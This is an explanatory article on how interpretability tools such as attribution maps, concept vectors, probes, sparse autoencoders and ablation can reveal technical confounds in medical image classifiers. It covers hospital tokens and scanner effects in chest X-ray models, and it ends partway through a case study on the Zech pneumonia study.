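# Using interpretability to detect technical confounds in trained models

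## What a technical confound is and how one can be looked for

A technical confound is a trace left in data by the way people collected, processed or labelled it. It correlates with the answer a machine-learning model has to predict but has no bearing on the question asked. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, where pneumonia was far more common in one system's X-rays than in the other's. The network did markedly worse on X-rays from a third system. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right about almost every X-ray from the first two, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the view. A classifier can therefore rank patients by their likelihood of pneumonia quite well using signs of which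 hospital took the X-ray, while learning little about their lungs.

Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test films carry the same marks as the training films. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same weakness in systems for detecting COVID-19. Interpretability research offers another way to look for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term for attempts to work out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing records only its outputs. If a classifier depends on a metal token, its internal calculations must carry some trace of the token, and a researcher who can inspect them may be able to find that trace.

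### Confounds, shortcuts, batch effects and annotation artifacts

A confound is a property of the data that a trained model may or may not use. A *shortcut*, in the narrow sense used here, is a confound that a trained model does use in its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. That definition includes recognizing cows by the grass behind them, even though the grass is there because cows graze and not because of anything the photographer did. Other researchers write about spurious correlations, simplicity bias, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to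 find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these terms share a goal but mostly cite their own members.

Laboratory scientists use the term *batch effect* for a systematic difference between groups of samples that comes from when, where or with what equipment they were processed. *Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data* lists machines, instruments, environmental conditions and handling personnel among the causes, and cites a retracted ovarian cancer study in which uncorrected batch effects produced false gene-expression signatures. A batch effect becomes a confound when it correlates with the label. If a laboratory runs all its tumour samples on Monday and all its healthy samples on Tuesday, the day of the week predicts cancer perfectly. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications*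 describes clinical studies with this sort of flaw, in which machine-learning accuracy was high but the data sets were later abandoned as useless.

*Annotation artifacts* come from the people or the procedure that wrote or labelled the examples. Annotators asked to write sentences that contradict other sentences may use "not" or "never" more often than ordinary speakers do, and a model can then spot contradictions by counting negations. Automatic labelling can also introduce artifacts. In the pneumonia study, software labelled one hospital's films from the radiologists' reports. It marked a film as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other hospitals' labels followed. This difference in labelling may explain part of the gap in pneumonia rates.

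Age, sex and ethnicity also let a model predict a label without the intended evidence, and this can harm patients just as much. Unlike technical confounds, they describe the patient rather than the measurement, and some are relevant to the diagnosis. Technical confounds are often correlated with these patient characteristics. Patients at Mount Sinai Hospital, the site with the high pneumonia rate, were 63.2 years old on average, compared with 46.9 at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a feature that identifies the hospital also roughly indicates the patient's age.

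*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes protected attributes, such as gender and ethnicity, from artifacts of data collection. It divides the artifacts into those unrelated to medicine, such as a scanner's watermark, and those that have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome, such as the marks dermatologists draw on skin. It also separates artifacts that occupy a definite spot in the image, such as rulers and band-aids, from those that affect the whole image, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners. This last distinction matters for detection because a heat map can highlight a ruler but has no obvious way to show a colour shift.

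### Training, held-out tests and external tests

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 of them. Training starts with labelled examples. A *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and a *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The training software moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this step many times. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, whether that pattern is in the lungs or in the tokens.

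Developers set some data aside to estimate how a trained model will perform on new cases. Zech and colleagues divided the patients at the two training hospitals into a training group (70%), a tuning group for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training (10%), and a test group used for neither training nor tuning (20%). *Held-out accuracy* is accuracy on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. Measuring it helps developers detect overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and fails on others.

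Testing on held-out data from the same source does not protect against a confound that runs through the whole source. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy example in which they trained a network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could solve the problem using at least three rules, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels. All three rules work equally well on held-out pictures from the same generator. A small standard network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

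An *external test* measures performance on data from a source that supplied no training data, such as another hospital. Medical studies usually report the results of both kinds of test as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked films only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If we draw one film with pneumonia and one without from the pooled data, the first comes from Mount Sinai about 91% of the time and the second comes from the NIH about 80% of the time, so the rule ranks the pair correctly in about 73% of draws. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital, and these ties count half.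 This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and the published figure for the test films is 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on held-out films from the same two hospitals, which is best compared with 0.861 rather than with the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On films from Indiana, the network reached 0.815.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A network processes an input in stages called layers, and the numbers a layer produces for that input are its *activations*. An *embedding* is a list of activations that represents the input. Developers often start from a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data, and reuse its embeddings for many tasks, so a scanner's trace in the embeddings can carry over to all of those tasks. *Internal analysis* covers any method that uses a model's gradients, activations or weights to find out what the model relies on.

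The most familiar product of such analysis is the heat map. *Attribution* methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and the simplest of them takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out a flaw in this. Where the output has levelled off, a tiny change to a pixel does nothing, and the pixel scores zero even if it made all the difference. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

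attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The attributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the whole change in output among the pixels. It is meant to show which parts of this image moved the output away from its baseline value.

The choice of baseline can hide a confound. Because the integrated gradients formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, a black border on an X-ray scores zero against a black baseline, however the network uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that each proof that uses axioms to single out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Some heat maps don't use gradients. Zech and colleagues made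 theirs from the activations of a late layer, which gave a coarse 7-by-7 grid.

A heat map can show that a corner of the film mattered and still leave open what it was about the corner. With TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the user names the suspect by example. To test for rulers in photographs of skin, one collects pictures with rulers and random pictures without them, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary points towards "ruler". The sensitivity of a class to the concept, for one image x, is then

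S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations and h for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S(x) is positive. It addresses the question of whether a push towards the concept inside the network raises the score for the class.

Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times against different random sets and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5. The score ignores the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the class score only slightly on every image still gets a 1. Pahde and colleagues warn that other features of the pictures can pull the classifier's direction away from the concept, and they recommend a different way of estimating the direction. The bigger limitation is that somebody has to suspect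 rulers before the method can test for them.

*Influence functions* lead from a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if a particular training example were absent, and estimate the answer without retraining:

influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, z the training example and z_test the case under study. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would make the test prediction worse (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Readers have to check the sign convention, because *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*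 (2020), which applies the method to language data, gives helpful examples a positive score. To search for confounds, one would check whether the most influential training films share the test film's disease or only its token.

For the pneumonia network, H would have about 48 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its single lowest point. Deep networks do not have a bowl-shaped loss, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite work in which the estimates differ from the results of actual retraining.

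A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's embeddings to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. The procedure is short: freeze the model, collect its embeddings, attach the property of interest (say, the make of scanner) as a label, train the probe, and measure its accuracy on unseen examples. High accuracy has more than one possible cause, since a flexible probe may simply memorise. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract:

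selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

Even a selective probe shows only that the model's representations contain the information. Belinkov reports experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes that probing cannot determine whether a task needs a property.

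All of these tools except attribution and influence functions need a named suspect. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites an embedding x as a longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ forces more of them to zero. Ideally, each feature ends up with one meaning, which a person or a language model can guess from the inputs that activate it most. Researchers can then explore what the model represents without choosing a concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known beforehand, but are useful for discovering unknown concepts. They give finding spurious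 correlations in health models as one use.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct embeddings can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Such a method could not, on its own, reliably separate pneumonia from a token that appeared on every pneumonia film and on no other. Barez and colleagues report other problems with SAEs: 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may never or almost never activate, and many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

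*Ablation* tests for a causal part directly. The researcher switches off a component or feature, usually by replacing its activations with some reference value, and watches the output. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component ablated ÷ performance with it intact)

If damaging a component lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60, the score would be 0.33, which is the drop divided by the original accuracy. This score should be compared with the scores for random components of the same size, because damage almost anywhere can lower performance. Measuring the effect on other behaviours is also recommended, to see whether the component matters for this one in particular.

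To make a *counterfactual image*, a generator looks for the smallest change to an input image that would flip the classifier's decision. The researcher then compares the two versions. If an X-ray changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy" when a token fades from its corner and the lungs stay the same, the researcher has strong reason to suspect that the token is a confound. The method counts as internal analysis when the generator follows the classifier's gradients, but it is closer to a behavioural test when the generator only tries out changes and records the classifier's outputs.

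### Behavioural tests

A *behavioural test* changes or selects the inputs and examines only the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. External tests are behavioural, and so are tests on selected cases. For example, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) excluded X-rays that show a chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung, and measured how far performance fell. Other tests edit the input, such as by covering a token or pasting it onto another film, or withhold the part that ought to matter and measure how well the model does with the rest.

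### Readable, used, technical

Any claim that a model relies on a technical confound raises the questions of whether the confound can be read from the model's internals, whether the model uses it, and whether it is really technical. Each question needs different evidence.

Readability is the easiest to establish, and probes and SAEs are the natural tools, but it is also easy to overrate. In the pneumonia study, a network whose only task was to recognise hospitals did so almost perfectly. This proves that the films carry the mark, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it. Retellings tend to lose this distinction. Both Geirhos and colleagues and Delzer and Bender describe the case as though a single network had recognised hospitals and predicted pneumonia.

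Showing that a model uses a confound requires an intervention or comparison that involves the model's own predictions. Ablation and edited inputs can provide this evidence. TCAV provides a weaker form of it, because it measures the effect of a very small change in the model's activations. The evidence in the pneumonia study was behavioural. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets in which one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other, and the networks improved on held-out films but not on films from Indiana. This is evidence that the networks relied on the hospital of origin. It does not show that they relied on the metal token in particular, since the study's maps showed that most regions of a film were enough to identify the hospital.

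Whether a feature is technical depends on how the data were produced, so inspecting a model alone cannot settle it. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two groups of films apart without error. The groups differed in scanner manufacturer, which is technical, but also in whether the patient was an inpatient, which is clinical. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the inpatient films and 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

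Genomics has the same difficulty, and its researchers disagree about what counts as a batch effect. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* includes biological differences between populations if they are unrelated to the signal of interest. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* describes technical differences as hard to separate from unknown biological ones. The usual correction protects the variables that researchers have listed and removes all other variation, including variation due to sex or genotype if they didn't list those.

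## What accuracy, behavioural tests and internal analysis can show in principle

An invented example helps show which tests can catch a shortcut. Suppose that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and that 80% of A's X-rays and 20% of B's come from patients with a certain disease. Each hospital puts its own tag in the corner of its X-rays. A *tag model* looks only at the tag, and labels every X-ray from A diseased and every X-ray from B healthy. It gets 800 right at each hospital, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A *lesion model* ignores the tag and looks at the lungs. It correctly identifies 80% of the diseased X-rays (its sensitivity) and 80% of the healthy ones (its specificity), so its accuracy is also 80%.

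Testing on held-out films in the same proportions cannot tell these models apart, whichever summary of the pooled results we use. Each model correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 diseased films and wrongly flags 200 of the 1,000 healthy ones, so both have the same sensitivity and specificity, and an AUROC of 0.8.

Hospital C uses a tag that is new to both models, and half of its patients are ill. The lesion model still scores 80% there. The tag model can no longer use the tag to tell ill patients from healthy ones, so it will be right about half the time, whether it labels every film diseased, labels every film healthy or labels films at random.

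A trained network is unlikely to rely on only one of the two clues, because it can lower its loss by combining them. A positive lesion reading multiplies the odds of disease by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and so does a tag from A. A film with both has odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease, while a film on which the clues disagree has a 50% chance. A model that ranks films this way is still right only 80% of the time, but its AUROC on held-out films rises from 0.80 to about 0.90. At hospital C, its AUROC falls back to 0.80. A network that does worse at a new hospital may therefore still have learned a good deal about the disease.

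The size of the drop can mislead in both directions. If hospital C has blurrier films, or patients at an earlier stage of the disease, a lesion model will lose accuracy there even if it uses no shortcut. If hospital C has few cases, a real drop may not show. Zech and colleagues found better performance on held-out films than on external ones in three of five comparisons, and they caution that the small number of pneumonia cases from Indiana may have hidden some drops.

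### Scoring each hospital separately

Developers who have no hospital C can look for the tag model in the data they already hold by computing AUROC separately for each hospital. The tag model gives every film from the same hospital the same score, so its AUROC within either hospital is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the lesion model. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, because both classify about 80% of the films from each hospital correctly. The tag model does so while classifying all 200 healthy films from A as diseased and all 200 diseased films from B as healthy.

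Accuracy can expose the tag model if we resample the test films so that half of those from each hospital are diseased. The tag model's accuracy then falls to 50%, while the lesion model's stays at 80%. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used resampling to compare racial groups. On one data set, their model wrongly labelled 25% of the eligible films from Black patients "no finding", with the overall rate set at 20%. After they balanced the test set for race, age and disease rate, the figure was 21%, so most of the gap between 25% and the overall rate came from the make-up of the test set.

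All of this works only if somebody recorded which hospital each film came from. If whoever merged the two collections dropped that field, nobody can easily separate the films again. Even with the hospital recorded, it exposes only confounds that differ between hospitals. For example, a network could still rank Mount Sinai's films by department.

### Confounds that survive an external test

The external test exposes the tag model because the link between tag and disease breaks at hospital C. More generally, let p be the share of diseased patients at the new hospital whose films carry some mark, and q the share of healthy patients whose films carry it. For a model that relies on the mark alone,

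(sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2 = (1 + p − q) ÷ 2

If the mark is A's tag, then p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 in the pooled films from A and B, so accuracy is 80%. No film from C has the tag, so p and q are both zero there and accuracy is 50%. At a hospital where the mark appeared mainly on healthy patients, the model would do worse than chance. But if p and q are the same everywhere, accuracy is too, and an external test won't reveal that the model relies on the mark.

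Portable X-ray machines could produce a confound like this, because staff bring them to patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Suppose that at hospitals A, B and C, staff use a portable machine for 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A *portable model* relies only on whether a film looks portable. It scores 80% on held-out films and at hospital C, and scoring each hospital separately does not reveal the confound either.

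| What the model relies on | Accuracy, held-out films from A and B | AUROC within A or within B | Accuracy at C | AUROC at C, one machine type at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 80% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Look of a portable film | 80% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Lesion | 80% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.8 |

Only the last column distinguishes the portable model from the lesion model. If hospital C has 1,000 patients, 500 of them have portable films, 400 diseased and 100 healthy, and the portable model classifies all 500 as diseased. To run this test, someone has to suspect that the machine type matters and know which machine took each film.

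Information about a technical confound can be hard to get. During the COVID-19 pandemic, portable scanners were easier to disinfect and staff could take them to dedicated wards. According to *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, the curators of this British collection therefore expected more portable films among patients with the virus. Every hospital has the same infection-control reason to use portable scanners, so a classifier that learned to associate portable films with COVID-19 could use that shortcut at other hospitals too. The curators had to estimate how many films were portable. They searched for the word "portable" in the body-part field, found eight scanner models that way, and counted every film from those models as portable, assuming that operators had forgotten to record this on the others.

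### Suppressors: features that matter but do not predict

The portable model and the lesion model reach equally good results by different calculations, which internal analysis may be able to tell apart. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for internal analysis in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle heuristics. Inspection can sometimes quickly show what a model relies on. No lung pixel affects the tag model's output, so the gradient for every lung pixel is zero on every film, and a model with that property cannot be using the lungs.

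It is harder to interpret a feature that does affect the output, because an accurate model may need a feature that has no connection with the disease. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a two-line example:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

In their setting, two sensors record brain activity, where y is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. For X-rays, y could be +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, x₁ the brightness of the lungs, and x₂ the brightness of the film's border. A longer exposure changes both brightnesses by d. The best linear model gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, because x₁ − x₂ = y. Yet x₂ is independent of y, and a model given only x₂ could do no better than guess. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*.

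A suppressor does not correlate with the label, so it is not a technical confound, but most tools for finding confounds would still flag it. The gradients for the lungs and the border are equally large. For a diseased film with d = 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assign 4 to the lungs and −3 to the border. The smallest edit that brings this film to the decision boundary lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises x₂ by 0.5, so half of the change is in the border. If d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, replacing x₂ with zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%. An auditor who saw the border highlighted and confirmed by ablation that the model needed it might wrongly report a shortcut.

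Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more general case. Both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c between them, and only x₁ carries any signal. The weights of the best linear classifier then satisfy

w₂ ÷ w₁ = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

The useless feature gets no weight if the noise is uncorrelated, but otherwise its share of the weight has no upper limit. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The model's output then has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone. Removing the suppressor, x₂, increases the squared error by w₁²c²s₁², so ablation makes it appear important whenever c is not zero.

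*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients, counterfactuals, and the widely used attribution methods LIME and SHAP. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same weakness in experiments. The 2024 paper draws the strong conclusion that these methods cannot answer questions about confounding, because they cannot distinguish features associated with the target from suppressors.

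For linear models, one remedy is to compute the covariance between each input and the model's output across the data. In the two-line example, the output equals y, so its covariance with the suppressor x₂ is zero. In the tag model, the output follows the tag exactly, so their covariance is not zero. The calculation needs a sample of the data as well as the model, and Haufe and Wilming's group has since extended the idea to some nonlinear models. It still does not separate a confound from a real sign of disease. In the pooled films, for example, the hospital tag and the lesion reading each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label.

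Part of the dispute is about what "important" should mean. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By that definition, the suppressor model's heat map is wrong, though a developer who wants to know which inputs the model's output depends on would call it right. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to answer this more modest question. It is a mistake, however, to conclude that the model treats the border as a sign of disease because its output depends on the border.

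A suppressor can also be harmful. Suppose that at a new hospital the border's brightness varies just as much as before but no longer follows the exposure of the lungs. The model then subtracts the wrong amount from every film, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 76%, worse than the 84% it would get from the lungs alone. An auditor who flagged the border would have been right to worry about this model, although their reason would have been wrong.

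### Readable information that the classifier ignores

Probes raise a different problem, because they can detect information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z₁, which measures the lesion, and z₂, which measures the hospital tag, and the classifier's output is z₁. A probe for the tag puts all its weight on z₂ and is always right, but changing z₂ would not change any diagnosis. Barez and colleagues mention one way this can happen in a real network, where an embedding may still hold information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

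The two kinds of information need not sit in separate numbers. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, where sorting by colour and sorting by shape both take the same two features but combine them differently. To put it in terms of the hospitals, let u be +1 for a diseased film and −1 for a healthy one, and let v be +1 for hospital A and −1 for B. Suppose the network stores

z₁ = (u + v) ÷ 2

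z₂ = (u − v) ÷ 2

A perfect disease classifier computes z₁ + z₂, which equals u, and a perfect probe for the hospital computes z₁ − z₂, which equals v. The classifier doesn't use the hospital, because v cancels in the sum. But if a researcher ablates z₁ alone, the classifier's accuracy on the films from A and B falls from 100% to 60%, and the researcher may take this as proof that the classifier depends on the number that encodes the hospital. The right test is to move the embedding along (1, −1), the direction that changes only the hospital. The classifier's weights are (1, 1), so the dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 and the diagnosis stays the same.

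A probe can appear to detect the tag in an embedding that doesn't contain it. The lesion model's yes-or-no output alone correctly identifies the hospital for 68% of the films, because most diseased films come from hospital A. To avoid this, the researcher has to test the probe separately on diseased and healthy films, because within each group the lesion reading doesn't help identify the hospital.

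Experiments confirm that networks store information their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* describes language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained one set of models only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that both models started with. When the embeddings started with random values instead, the accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%.

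Glocker and colleagues found that a probe could read a patient's race from the embeddings of an X-ray disease classifier with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. Probing a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and probing one with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The disease classifier's result therefore provides almost no evidence about what it learned from its own training. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the information. Race is not a technical confound, but the same reasoning applies to technical confounds.

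Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how easily patient attributes can be read from a model's embeddings and how much classifiers use them. They took embeddings of 230,697 X-rays, subtracted the part that a linear model could predict from an attribute such as sex, retrained a classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded the drop in AUROC. Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes. The strength of the association between attribute and finding explained about half of the variation in these drops.

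This is good evidence that being able to read an attribute from embeddings is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it, though it covers only linear use. A small neural network could still predict sex from the cleaned embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97. Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, it may have learned to rely on other features instead of those they removed. The drops in performance therefore show how much a new linear classifier benefits from the attribute, and a classifier already in use might depend on it more heavily.

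Removal tests that rely on a probe to find what to remove have a further weakness. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that if a concept correlates with the main label in certain ways, a probe for the concept will also use features of the main task. This can happen even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, because a standard training method selects the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, and the extra features can widen that gap.

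In the simple embedding where z₁ is the lesion and z₂ the tag, suppose the probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) when the correct one is (0, 1). Removing that direction changes the classifier's output from z₁ to

0.64 z₁ − 0.48 z₂

A classifier that ignored the tag now depends on it. For a patient with a lesion score of 1 and a tag score of 2, the classifier's output changes from +1 (diseased) to −0.32 (healthy). Accuracy falls, and a researcher who takes this as evidence that the original classifier used the tag will be wrong.

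Sources differ on how much a failed probe proves. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence because it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at that point in the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* suggests that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. The strength of the evidence depends largely on which layer the researcher probes. An early layer may contain the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read but later layers can use. In the last layer of a typical classifier, the output is a linear function of the embedding, so if no linear function of that embedding predicts the property better than chance, the output does not predict it either.

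### Technical or real

Even if a researcher has avoided all these traps and shown that a model depends on a feature that really does predict the label, it may still be unclear whether the feature is a technical confound. Suppose the feature is 1 on 80% of diseased films and 20% of healthy ones at every hospital, and the model simply outputs it. This describes both the lesion model and the portable model. The two have the same weights, activations and error rates, so no calculation based on those alone could tell them apart.

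In practice a heat map may help, because it shows where the feature is. If it highlights the corner of the film, a radiologist will dismiss the finding as a shortcut. But the radiologist is relying on the knowledge that lungs do not extend into the corner, and the model does not supply it.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can mean different things in different data. In the two-line example, with weights 1 and −1, the second weight cancels noise if the two features share a disturbance. If the features are independent, the same weight could mean that x₂ tends to be lower in diseased patients and adds evidence of its own. One can tell these cases apart by checking whether x₂ correlates with the label in a sample of the data. But when a confound and a real effect of the disease correlate with the label equally well, distinguishing them requires knowing what caused what. *Feature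 salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding causally, as a hidden factor that influences both the feature and the label.

For the portable films, the answer depends on hospital routine, specifically who orders a portable X-ray, for which patients, and whether the order comes before or after the diagnosis. It also depends on the task. The look of a portable machine is a technical confound if the model has to say whether a film shows pneumonia, but it is useful evidence if the model has to predict which patients will need intensive care, because it suggests that the patient could not get out of bed. Portable films make up 60.5% of the collection that Kim and colleagues used, so the distinction could affect many patients.

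The meaning of a single unit inside a network can be ambiguous in the same way. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron causes the model to choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would mean the model is following Spanish grammar. The training data can't distinguish these readings because the two concepts always coincide. That requires testing the model on new sentences about men who are not doctors or doctors who are not men.

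To tell whether a unit detects portable machines or fluid in the lungs, a researcher would need films of healthy patients from portable machines and films of ill patients from fixed ones. A behavioural test requires the same films, so internal analysis does not remove the need to collect them. It can help earlier, by giving a researcher who has never thought about machine types a reason to look into them.

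## Case studies: hospital marks and scanners in medical image classifiers

The best-known examples of shortcuts in trained models come from medical imaging, and the role of internal analysis differed from case to case. In some, a heat map highlighted a mark on the film, which researchers then tested. In several others, researchers had already found the problem by comparing groups of patients, and the maps only helped illustrate it.

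### Confounds found by comparing groups of films

Zech and colleagues wanted to know whether a pneumonia classifier would work outside the hospitals that supplied its training films. A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out films from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Networks trained at just one hospital did about as well on that hospital's own films, with 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, so pooling the data had barely helped the network tell ill patients from healthy ones within a hospital. The high overall score came largely from giving Mount Sinai's patients higher pneumonia scores than the NIH's.

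To test this explanation, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were split between the hospitals. They then trained a new network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, held-out films from both | AUROC, films from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
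| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was, the better the networks did on held-out films, whichever hospital had more of it. A rule that looked only at the hospital would score about 0.76 on the groups with the largest difference and 0.5 on the group with none. On the Indiana films, the networks did worse as the difference grew, but this result is much less certain because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest Indiana figures overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819).

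The heat maps came from the network that recognised hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Across 100 NIH films, an average of about 36 of a map's 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and every film had at least 21 such squares. The metal token stood out only after the researchers subtracted each film's average score from all its squares. Pictures that highlight the token therefore leave out most of the evidence the network could have used.

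Zech and colleagues noticed another difference only when they went through the images by hand, after a network had already learned to tell the emergency department's films from the inpatient ones. The emergency department's Fujifilm machines stored films with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and added distinctive text.

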